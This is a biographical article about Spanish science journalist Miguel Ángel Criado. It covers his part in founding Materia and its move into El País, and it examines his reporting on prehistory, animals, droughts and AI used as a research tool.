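# Miguel Ángel Criado: science journalist at El País and Materia

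## Training, earlier newsrooms and the founding of Materia

Miguel Ángel Criado is a Spanish science journalist who writes for Materia, the science section of the newspaper El País. He and six other journalists started Materia in 2012 as an independent news site, and it became the paper's science section two years later. In the spring of 2026 GICD, a University of Murcia site that collects science headlines, listed his El País article on a Neanderthal infant, and it later listed another on deliberate burning as a defence against forest fires.

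### Before Materia

Documents on Criado's training and first jobs are scarce. A newspaper's staff page, with its short biography, would be the natural place to look for these details. Published accounts of how Materia began cover the newsroom more than the people in it. They name Criado but don't mention a degree, a first employer or a date for either.

Público, a national daily that began in 2007, is the only earlier newsroom that can be inferred for Criado from these sources. Patricia Fernández de Lis, who ran Público's science section and later directed Materia, recalled in *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios* (2021) that Materia's founders first came together at Público when the paper was new. On the day Materia's site opened, a blogger at escepticos.es, a Spanish sceptics' site, wrote that its staff were former members of Público's science section.

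Since Criado was one of the founders, he very probably worked on that desk at some point. But both statements are about a group, and the speaker who said "we" at a prize-giving may not have meant to describe each of the seven people's careers exactly. Neither statement shows when Criado joined Público, which subjects he covered there, or whether he still worked there when the paper cut its staff in 2012.

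Público's science desk had seven people who filled three or four pages a day, making it one of the largest science sections in the European press, according to *Patricia Fernández de Lis*, a biography that the Canary Islands astrophysics institute (IAC) published for a 2015 meeting. In a 2013 interview with Mètode, a science magazine from Valencia, Fernández de Lis remembered four to six pages. She also recalled that the section regularly had two articles among the ten most visited on Público's website, and that a piece about a European Space Agency mission still came seventh on the day Spain won the football World Cup.

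She said in the same interview that a science journalist needs curiosity and common sense. She added that a scientific education helps, but that she did not much care whether her reporters were scientists as long as they were good journalists. Criado's place in her team therefore does not show what he studied.

### How the site began

Público stopped printing in February 2012 and continued only as a website. The closure left 126 people without jobs, including Fernández de Lis, according to *Changing times*, an article in the São Paulo research foundation's magazine, Pesquisa FAPESP. Readers who missed the paper and did not want science to disappear from the news then sent messages. Fernández de Lis told Mètode that many of the messages came from strangers and that they helped persuade the group to continue on its own.

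Fernández de Lis argued that in a crisis, Spanish newspapers put their remaining staff on the subjects where they all compete, such as politics, the economy and sport, and drop the science, health and environmental reporting that would set them apart. She and her colleagues founded Materia because they did not expect any other outlet to give science the room it had at Público. They chose the web because they thought science communication was already happening online, where they saw many Spanish-language blogs about science but little science news.

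Materia opened on 3 July 2012, according to an escepticos.es post, and Pesquisa FAPESP also gives July 2012. IAC lists Fernández de Lis as the site's director from 3 June, which may be a one-month error or may refer to work before the launch. The escepticos.es post is better evidence for the opening because it was published that day.

The first office was in the basement of an Evangelical church building on Calle Noviciado, in central Madrid. The team shared the space with a refugee aid centre, whose staff told them that an asylum seeker had about a 2% chance of a favourable answer. Fernández de Lis joked in her speech that the odds for a new science outlet were perhaps similar, though she acknowledged that the journalists' situation was nowhere near as hard. A lawyer who helped them set up the company saw that they ran it with a great deal of trust and almost no protocol, and predicted that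 they would be fighting bitterly within months. A well-known journalist reminded them that such ventures fail.

*Spanish Science Site Materia Builds Audience via Creative Commons* (Fernandez, 2013) describes the site seven months after its launch, when it was still independent. Fernández de Lis led a team of seven in a physical newsroom, where, she said, they talked constantly about what they were publishing. The site's founding statement distinguished it from outlets that gather freelance pieces without an editorial structure, and ruled out a "catalog of gadgets and commercial launches." Materia covered science, health, the environment and technology, and published five reports a day, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. With so small a team, a reporter could hardly have kept to one narrow subject.

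Materia's money came from several small sources. Pesquisa FAPESP mentions sponsors, whom Fernández de Lis had to win over with her professional reputation, a job she had never done before. In her speech she thanked patrons who expected nothing in return, designers who helped with the website and logo, and scientists who lent the project their prestige. The site also took advertising, but excluded horoscopes, fad diets, polluting companies and anything the team considered offensive. In early 2013 it was planning conferences, special editions for tablets and phones, and an appeal for donations. Fernández de Lis told Maite Fernandez that readers "have to start realizing that doing good journalism costs money."

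Materia published its articles under a Creative Commons licence, a standard copyright permission granted in advance, so any outlet could reprint them in full if it credited the source. By February 2013 more than 200 publications had done so, including El Comercio in Peru, El Observador in Uruguay and 20 Minutos in Spain. Pesquisa FAPESP instead reports agreements with nearly 200 Spanish-language newspapers. The licence didn't require agreements, though a newspaper that reprinted articles every week may well have wanted one.

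Fernández de Lis conceded that reprints earned nothing directly, but argued that every republished article made the site better known and that incoming links raised its position in Google's results. She also made the civic argument that a country that wants to prosper has to invest in science, and that spreading the results is part of that investment. The audience grew. In February 2013 the site reported 185,000 unique visitors a month, 70% of them in Spain and 30% in Latin America. After a year it had drawn a total of 1.5 million visitors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

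The policy makes it harder to trace what Criado wrote in those two years. The easiest version of an article to find may be a copy or summary on another site, which can have a later date than the original.

### Who counts as a founder

In 2021 the Materia team received a prize organised by CSIC, Spain's national research council, and the foundation of the bank BBVA. Fundación BBVA's *Premios y Ayudas CSIC* (2021), the awards booklet, lists Miguel Ángel Criado in the "equipo fundador", or founding team, with Fernández de Lis, Manuel Ansede, Francisco Doménech, Nuño Domínguez, Daniel Mediavilla and Javier Salas. It says these seven created Materia in 2012 as an independent digital project. CSIC's press release (2021) has the same names and almost the same sentence.

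The two documents come from the joint organisers of one prize, so they count as one source, and they date from nine years after the launch. Their list is still credible because the seven people named received the prize themselves and would probably have objected to a mistake. The number also matches the team of seven that Maite Fernandez described in 2013, if her count included the director. No source describes Criado as joining after the launch.

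It is fair to call Criado a "co-founder", but only in the sense that he belonged to the group that created the site. Pesquisa FAPESP's account centres on Fernández de Lis, who it reports had long been thinking about an alternative, put together a team, found sponsors and established the website. The two versions are compatible, since one person can organise a project that seven people start, but they suggest that the business side fell mostly to her. The anecdote about the lawyer shows that there was a company, but these accounts don't cover who owned it, or whether Criado put in money or held a share.

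The label can also obscure the fact that Criado and the other six founded Materia as a separate site, which came to El País through a later deal. Live Forever Club's *Manuel Ansede*, a short profile of one of the six, calls him "co-founder of Materia, the Science section of EL PAÍS," which readers could take to mean that he set up a department of the newspaper.

### The move into El País

That deal took effect in the autumn of 2014. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that in September El País began to republish Materia's news on an exclusive basis, and Fernández de Lis became the paper's editor-in-chief for science and technology. She had worked at El País for more than ten years before joining Público. According to a notice for a talk she gave in October 2015, the new section was celebrating its first anniversary that month, so readers may have first seen it a few weeks after the formal change.

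The terms are not public in any detail, so it is unclear whether El País bought the company, paid for its articles or hired the reporters one by one. In IAC's *The Severo Ochoa award has given an impulse to excellence in science*, the interviewer explains her post as the result of an agreement between the newspaper and Materia, and describes the site as "now associated with El País." This wording suggests two separate organisations with a contract. By 2021, CSIC was writing that the website had become the science section. The partnership may have become a merger over those years, or the later phrase may just be shorter.

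None of these accounts lists who moved and when. Fernández de Lis moved in September 2014. Javier Salas has contributed to El País since the same year, according to *Javier Salas*, a biography on CASW Showcase, an American science writers' site. There is no individual starting date for Criado, but 2014 is likely because he belonged to the founding team and later had bylines in the section.

The most obvious gain for the reporters was readers. Fernández de Lis called the newspaper's support the definitive leap to a much wider public, and the prize jury noted that Materia's work now ran in both the printed and the digital El País. With a large newspaper behind it, the team presumably no longer depended on whatever sponsors its director could find. The pace seems to have held steady, since after the move Pesquisa FAPESP still counted five reports a day. The name also survived. In 2022 ESMH's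 *Scientist*, a page of the European Science-Media Hub, introduced Fernández de Lis as chief editor of Materia.

The evidence about the team's independence is one-sided. Fernández de Lis said that El País had offered the team trust and freedom from the beginning, but she was an editor at the paper and was thanking it while accepting a prize. In the same speech, she said that a newsroom needs a strong specialist team because newspaper editors tend to want headlines with clear and forceful answers to problems that are complex and still changing. She did not name El País, but after 2014 Criado and his colleagues worked for a general newspaper, where they could face such editors, unlike at a small site run by its own reporters.

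The agreement probably ended the open licence, at least for other newspapers, because a newspaper with exclusive rights to new articles cannot easily share them with 200 others. Copies of the section's work still appeared elsewhere. Criado (2023), on bees near high-voltage pylons, is an English repost on the site of CILAC, a Latin American and Caribbean science forum.

Brief biographies can easily misreport the 2021 prize, which went jointly to the seven members of the founding team, including Criado. It was worth 40,000 euros and was awarded in the category for specialised journalists. The jury praised the quality of the team's journalism since its foundation and called it the world reference for science communication in Spanish, but did not single out Criado's articles. Four of the seven jurors held posts at CSIC, a research body of the kind Materia reports on, and two worked for the foundation,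 so their praise is best read as the esteem of the Spanish scientific establishment. Joint entries are an ordinary part of the competition, and CSIC's *Preguntas frecuentes* (2023) allows them when the entrants have worked together on their science communication.

In the same year, Salas and Mariano Zafra won a AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award, an American prize, for "A room, a bar and a classroom", their illustrated explanation of how the coronavirus spreads through the air. Criado had no part in this award. CSIC listed the piece, the most read in the history of El País with more than 12 million readers, among Materia's achievements.

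## The science he covers and how he reports it

### Ten articles in six weeks

Between 3 April and 12 May 2023, the CILAC forum reposted ten articles by Criado in English. Four of them are about humans as a species. In one, he reported that people on the Catalan coast were already sewing their clothes 40,000 years ago, based on a pierced bone from a site near Barcelona. In another, he reported that a new method had recovered a woman's DNA from a pendant she wore 20,000 years ago. He also covered a comparison of the genomes of 240 species, which identified 10,000 pieces of DNA that humans lack, and an analysis of how a hundred societies explain disease, disaster and war through gods and witches.

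Two articles are about the brain, one on a newly discovered network that links thought with movement and one on a decoder of brain scans. Two are about animals, one on how little elephant seals sleep and one on how badly bees pollinate near power lines. He also wrote about flash droughts, which set in within weeks, and interviewed Emilio Chuvieco, a geographer who directs a European project that uses satellites and a laser system to study wildfire risk. The genome article could also count as animal biology, and the bee article as environmental news.

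All ten articles except the Chuvieco interview report new research. Criado also changed subject quickly. CILAC dates the sewing article 12 April, the drought article 13 April and the wildfire interview 15 April. The ten articles span forty days, an average of one every four days, but he probably wrote more, since CILAC had no reason to include everything.

CILAC chose the ten articles it reposted over these six weeks, so they are not a survey of his career. Its list of his articles runs to 16 pages, so these ten are roughly a sixteenth of those it has reposted, and nobody outside El País can easily tell what share of his work that list covers. The forum has ties to UNESCO's office in Montevideo and keeps sections on open science, women in science and artificial intelligence. Its editors presumably chose articles for Latin American readers interested in science policy, and may have passed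 over those too specific to Spain.

None of the ten is about astronomy, physics or clinical medicine. That could also reflect CILAC's selection, but a second source suggests a gap in his coverage of spaceflight, at least.

### Earlier and later bylines

The second source is GICD, the University of Murcia's headline feed. Around mid-April 2026, it listed four articles from El País's science section. Criado wrote one about Amud 7, a Neanderthal infant whose bones suggest that Neanderthals grew faster than modern humans in their first years. His fellow founder Francisco Doménech wrote another, about NASA's plans to land on the Moon. Around late May, the feed again listed four El País articles, including one by Criado and one by Doménech about the Moon. Two snapshots are limited evidence, but they fit a newsroom where someone other than Criado writes most of the space coverage.

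Criado and Fernández de Lis both seem to cover animals. Fernández de Lis wrote the April article on how a colony of naked mole-rats replaced its queen, a subject similar to Criado's coverage of elephant seals.

Criado's article in the May snapshot covers social science. It reports a study in which thousands of people in 36 countries played immigration officers and said which migrants they would prefer. They favoured young, educated women who spoke the language. The least popular attributes were being Muslim, coming for economic reasons and having a disability. His third known byline of 2026 is the article on deliberate burning.

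García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* lists four of Criado's articles under climate change. The first appeared in Materia on 16 May 2013, with a headline describing the scientific consensus that humans cause climate change as almost absolute. The other three ran in El País: one in 2016 on a small ice age that may have changed ancient history, one in 2017 on giving up meat and cars and having fewer children for the sake of the climate, and one in 2019 on how climate change is affecting birds.

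García Landa teaches at the University of Zaragoza and has written a blog post titled "There is no climate emergency", which he also lists. He chose the four articles for his own purposes, so their number doesn't indicate how often Criado wrote about climate. They do show that Criado was covering the subject by 2013 and still covering it in 2019. Two of them combine climate with his other interests, ancient history in the 2016 article and zoology in the 2019 one.

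Nothing in the bylines suggests that the mix of subjects has changed since 2023. Each of the three articles from 2026 fairly closely resembles at least one of the ten from 2023. The article on the Neanderthal infant is similar to those on prehistoric sewing and the pendant, and the one on deliberate burning is similar to the Chuvieco interview. The migration study compares attitudes across many countries, much as the study of gods and witches compared beliefs across many societies.

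Three articles are too few to show a modest shift, though. For instance, two of the ten articles from 2023 are about the brain, and none of the three from 2026 are. If a fifth of his articles were still about the brain, a random three would include none on the subject about half the time.

### Three articles beside their studies

Criado does not seem to have explained in public how he works, either in interviews or in talks. The interviews about Materia's approach to science journalism are with Fernández de Lis. His articles are therefore the only guide, but the reposts contain little more than headlines and the short summaries below them. The repost of the bee article is the fullest, with a paragraph of text.

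Molina-Montenegro, Acuña-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Electromagnetic fields disrupt the pollination service by honeybees*, asked whether the field around a power line makes bees worse pollinators. They worked outdoors and in the laboratory, and measured the activity of genes and proteins involved in stress and behaviour. *Study finds power line EMF impacts honeybees, pollination, and plant ecosystems*, a summary by the American environmental news service EHN, reports that exposure changed the activity of genes related to navigation, foraging and learning, and that bees under stronger fields visited fewer flowers. According to the summary, the plants then made fewer seeds, and the local vegetation became sparser and less varied.

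Criado's version reverses the order. CILAC's *Los campos electromagnéticos de las torres de alta tensión* begins with something a walker could notice, fewer flowers near a pylon, and traces it to stressed bees. It then describes Chilean entomologists' experiments in poppy fields and in the laboratory, the changes in gene activity and the loss of seeds. The paragraph reads like the opening of a news story, though the forum may have condensed it.

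It omits the bees' behaviour, which connects the stress to the seeds. Gabriel Ballesteros, one of the researchers, told New Scientist that the bees flew towards the flowers near the lines but then preferred to stay away. Microwave News' *ELF EMFs Disrupt Bee Ecology* reprinted his remark. Criado's standfirst covers the point more loosely, stating that insects pollinate worse near the pylons.

The standfirst also mentions that the research combined experiments in natural surroundings with laboratory tests. Land under a power line can differ from the land around it in several ways, for example because crews clear the vegetation, so a shortage of flowers there would not be enough to show that the electromagnetic field was the cause. A laboratory test can isolate the field, so a reader who knows that the team did both has some reason to take the causal claim seriously.

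The headline, "Electromagnetic fields from high voltage pylons stress bees", is unhedged, but Criado was no more certain than the researchers, who wrote that their study "provides conclusive evidence" of harm to pollination. Microwave News, a newsletter on the health effects of electromagnetic radiation, quoted that sentence with approval. Criado may still have been too certain, because a single study seldom settles a question like this. Reporters usually tell readers so by quoting a scientist who had no part in the work, but a one-paragraph repost is too short to show whether he did that.

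The article goes beyond the experiments in two places. The standfirst says "insects" where the study tested honeybees, which slightly broadens the finding. The last sentence of CILAC's paragraph says the same thing could be happening along the entire line and to other pollinating insects, a conjecture marked as such by "could". The paragraph has no figures, so readers cannot tell how many seeds the plants lost or how near to a pylon the effect begins.

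The elephant seal article has a bolder headline, which calls the seals "the mammals that sleep the least", at two hours a day in ten-minute naps. The two-hour figure is correct for seals at sea. Science News' *Northern elephant seals sleep just two hours a day at sea* more carefully described the seals as "rivaling" African elephants for the least sleep on record among mammals. On land, the seals seem to catch up on the sleep they missed, according to Michigan Public's *Think you're tired* (2023). The record in Criado's headline is therefore at best a tie, and it holds only for the part of the year the seals spend at sea.

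His standfirst credits the discovery to "monitoring hundreds of these animals", which describes only half the method. The researchers recorded brain activity in 13 young females, five in a laboratory and eight in the wild, according to Polarjournal's *The extraordinary sleeping patterns of Elephant seals* (2023). The recordings showed that a seal sleeping during a dive stops swimming, turns upside down and spirals downwards like a falling leaf. One animal finished its nap on the seafloor. According to Michigan Public, the scientists then compared these movements with the dive records of 334 adult females they had tagged over twenty years to estimate how long seals in general sleep at sea.

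The two-hour figure is therefore based on the hundreds of animals, but the finding about deep sleep, the subject of the standfirst, is based on the 13. A reader would reasonably assume that scientists had monitored the brains of hundreds of sleeping seals.

The standfirst's claim about the danger from orcas and sharks is better supported. Whales and eared seals can rest one half of the brain while the other stays alert, but elephant seals, like humans, sleep with both halves at once, as Polarjournal points out. A sleeping elephant seal cannot look out for predators, so it naps in deep, dark water, where they are less of a threat.

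The drought article's headline describes flash droughts as "breaking out across the planet", and the standfirst attributes "more and faster droughts" to climate change. *Droughts developing more rapidly says global study*, from the Met Office, the British weather service that employs one of the study's authors, reports that flash droughts became more frequent in 74% of 33 world regions, above all in North and East Asia, the Sahara and Europe. "Across the planet" is fair for about three quarters of the regions, but it obscures the exceptions.

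"More" is harder to defend. Science News reported that flash droughts are replacing the slower kind, and *Flash droughts are becoming the new normal* (Cavallito, 2023) described the study in the same way. The main finding is thus a change in how droughts begin. This gives farmers less warning, but it doesn't mean that there are more droughts in total. Criado's standfirst may well refer only to flash droughts, since it goes on to mention "these sudden events", but its first half reads more broadly.

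The dates also differ slightly. The standfirst refers to the last 70 years, but according to Cavallito, the soil moisture data run from 1951 to 2014. They therefore cover 64 years and end nine years before the article appeared. Other outlets rounded the period to six decades.

All three articles appeared promptly. CILAC dates the bee article to the day Science Advances published the paper, and the drought and seal articles are dated one day before the issues of Science that contain the studies. Large journals usually send papers to reporters some days ahead, on condition that they hold their stories until a fixed hour, and Criado very probably worked from such copies. This gives reporters time to read the paper and call other scientists, but it also lets the journals decide much of what gets covered each week. Newsrooms in several countries covered the same seal and drought studies that April.

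Judging Criado's reporting by these headlines alone would be unfair, because newspaper editors often write or rewrite them. Fernández de Lis has complained that editors want forceful headlines. Translation into English can also obscure their meaning. Chuvieco's headline begins "What was once an attempt is now 4,000 hectares burned", where "attempt" is almost certainly a literal translation of *conato*, a Spanish word for a fire that firefighters put out at the start.

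Still, other articles by Criado also have a firm headline over a softer standfirst. In his article on the hundred societies, explaining nature through gods and witches is "universal" in the headline but something humans "tend" to do in the standfirst. In the article that UMU listed, Amud 7 "shows" in the headline that Neanderthals developed faster, while in the standfirst the infant's bones "indicate" a difference in growth. The weaker verb suits a conclusion that relies on one small skeleton. The 2016 article is an exception, since its headline used "could" for the claim that a small ice age changed ancient history.

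## How artificial intelligence became one of his subjects

Two of Criado's known articles involve artificial intelligence, both as a tool for research in another field. One is about the search for new materials and probably dates from the autumn of 2022, and the other is about decoding brain scans and dates from the spring of 2023. He may have come to AI by covering research that had begun to depend on it, though two articles are too few to establish that.

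No technology article by Criado is known from Materia's independent years or before, although the site covered technology from its launch, so he could have written about AI that early. His earliest known article on any subject is the 2013 one on the climate consensus.

### New alloys

IMDEA Materials, a research institute in Getafe, near Madrid, announced on its website that its director, José Manuel Torralba, had spoken to Criado for El País about AI's role in discovering "the materials of the future". The announcement is undated and does not name a study.

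*Artificial intelligence to discover new materials*, a note published by the Spanish research centre Tecnalia on 6 November 2022, describes an El País article about a study in *Science* in which researchers used machine learning to find new alloys. The article quoted Jon Mikel Sánchez, a Tecnalia researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on alloys of this type.

Tecnalia mentions neither Criado nor Torralba, but the two notes probably concern the same article, because a reporter covering a foreign study for a Spanish newspaper might well call two materials scientists in Spain. Tecnalia places the article in the technology section, but this is a weak objection because Materia's director took charge of both science and technology when she moved to El País. A stronger objection is that AI-designed materials were in the news again later, for example in November 2023, when Google DeepMind announced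 its predictions of new crystals. Torralba could have been commenting on something like that.

If this was a single article, it almost certainly covered the study *Machine learning-enabled high-entropy alloy discovery* (2022). Criado would have written it between 6 October, the date of the press release, and 6 November, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a daily news subject.

A traditional alloy is one main metal with small amounts of other elements. A high-entropy alloy mixes several elements in large proportions, so there are millions of possible recipes, far more than anyone could make and test. The researchers wanted alloys that behave like Invar, an iron-nickel alloy that is useful in precision instruments because it hardly changes size as the temperature changes.

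The researchers used active learning, a method in which a model helps choose the next experiments and then learns from the results. *Discovering new materials with the help of machine learning* (2022), a press release from the Max Planck institute for iron research in Düsseldorf (MPIE), describes the steps. Each round produced about 20 suggested compositions. The researchers ranked them, then made and measured the top three. They combined the model's predictions with physical calculations and these measurements, and repeated the cycle six times.

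They tested 17 alloys in total and found two that expand by about two millionths of their length per degree at room temperature. A one-metre bar would grow by about two thousandths of a millimetre per degree.

The method is attractive mainly because it works with very little data. MPIE contrasts it with better-known successes of machine learning, which relied on almost unlimited data from sources such as video games or a large part of the text on the internet. Metallurgists rarely have that much data, because someone has to melt, cast and measure each new alloy.

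Two successes in 17 attempts do not by themselves show how much the machine learning contributed, although the result sounds impressive for a search through millions of recipes. To judge that, one would want to know how many good alloys experienced metallurgists would have found if they had chosen the 17 themselves.

Tecnalia says four new alloys expand no more than the most stable ones in use, which is a better result than the study's. Reference works usually list ordinary Invar's expansion as one to two millionths per degree, so the two best new alloys come close to it but do not clearly beat it. The number four may come from the El País article or from Tecnalia's reading of it, so it would be unfair to call it Criado's mistake.

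Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Material exploration through active learning* (2026) credits the earlier team with discovering several previously untested materials using little training data. Unlike the earlier work, it estimates the properties of materials with a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms, trained on quantum-mechanical calculations.

This should be much faster than making alloys in a furnace. But according to the 2022 study, high-entropy alloys are so complicated that it is hard to simulate them accurately enough for alloy design. Although the 2026 paper describes its computational method as validated, candidates that look promising in a simulation still need to be made and measured to test the predictions.

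### A decoder for brain scans

CILAC dates Criado's article "A decoder reads the thoughts recorded by a brain scanner" to 1 May 2023. In the standfirst, Criado says AI enabled the decoder to capture the meaning of sentences better than their exact words.

Functional MRI, the usual scanner for this kind of research, tracks blood flow in the brain. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to brain activity, while people speak two or three words a second, so each image blends the traces of many words. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, can help by proposing likely sentences, and the decoder can then keep those that would best explain the scan. Because the words are blended, this method may recover the meaning, for example that someone heard about a late train, without recovering the exact wording.

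The headline is again bolder than the standfirst. "Reads the thoughts" suggests access to whatever a person is thinking, while the standfirst limits the claim to the general sense of sentences. The repost's two lines omit how many people the researchers scanned, how often the decoder was right and what it could not do, although the full article may well have covered all three. A reader worried about privacy would also want to know whether the decoder works on someone who does not cooperate.

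The headline does not mention AI, and the standfirst mentions it only at the end, as the reason the system works. This order makes sense for general readers, who probably care more about what a machine can learn from a brain than about the software, but it leaves the AI unexplained.

### AI systems and their risks

No known article by Criado is about how AI systems themselves behave or the harm they might do, which are different subjects from scientists' use of AI.

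At least one other reporter, González Pascual, was covering AI policy in the same period. In late March 2023, CILAC reposted an article by González Pascual about a group of AI experts who broke with the government. On 22 April, nine days before the decoder article, it reposted González Pascual's interview with Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official who promoted an international declaration on the ethics of algorithms.

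CILAC's choices are slightly better evidence of Criado's coverage of AI than of his coverage of most subjects, because the forum has an AI section and its editors had a reason to pick such articles. Only one of the ten articles of his that they reposted that spring mentions AI, most likely because he wrote little else about it in those weeks. None of his three known articles from 2026 is about AI either.

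The known articles are still a very small part of his work. At one article every four days, his minimum pace in the spring of 2023, he would have written more than a thousand since Materia joined El País. A few dozen of those could easily be about AI, including some about its dangers. But the known articles are not enough to call AI one of his regular subjects.

### Reporting a view and holding it

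Criado has made no known public statement of his own views on the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. His articles are a poor guide to those views, because a news reporter's job is largely to pass on what other people have found or believe.

The interview with Ramos, which is not by Criado, illustrates the difference between a source's opinions and a reporter's. Its headline quotes her: "The question is not whether artificial intelligence has to be regulated, but how". The standfirst adds that she believes technology should have to meet quality standards before it goes on sale, as medicines do. Both are her opinions, and the interviewer could agree, disagree or have no firm view. Similarly, Sánchez told El País that discovering materials with AI was "a significant step forward". If Criado was the reporter who quoted him, that shows only that Criado thought the assessment worth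 printing.

A reporter who covers a researcher's warning about AI has judged the warning newsworthy and the researcher worth hearing, but does not necessarily agree with the warning. The same reporter may quote a critic in the same article or cover the opposite conclusion a month later.

Criado's two articles about AI as a scientific instrument don't form a pattern that suggests a point of view, and they certainly don't show that he is relaxed about the technology's dangers. Readers could reasonably suspect a point of view if a journalist wrote fifty articles about AI that all featured alarmed researchers and no sceptics. Even then, an editor might have assigned the articles, or the journals might have published mostly alarming results.

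A signed opinion column or an interview in which he answered the questions would be much better evidence of his views on AI. The closest thing available is Materia's founding statement, which bans gadget catalogues. As a founder he presumably agreed with the ban, but it concerns what deserves coverage, and someone could support it while being either hopeful or fearful about AI.
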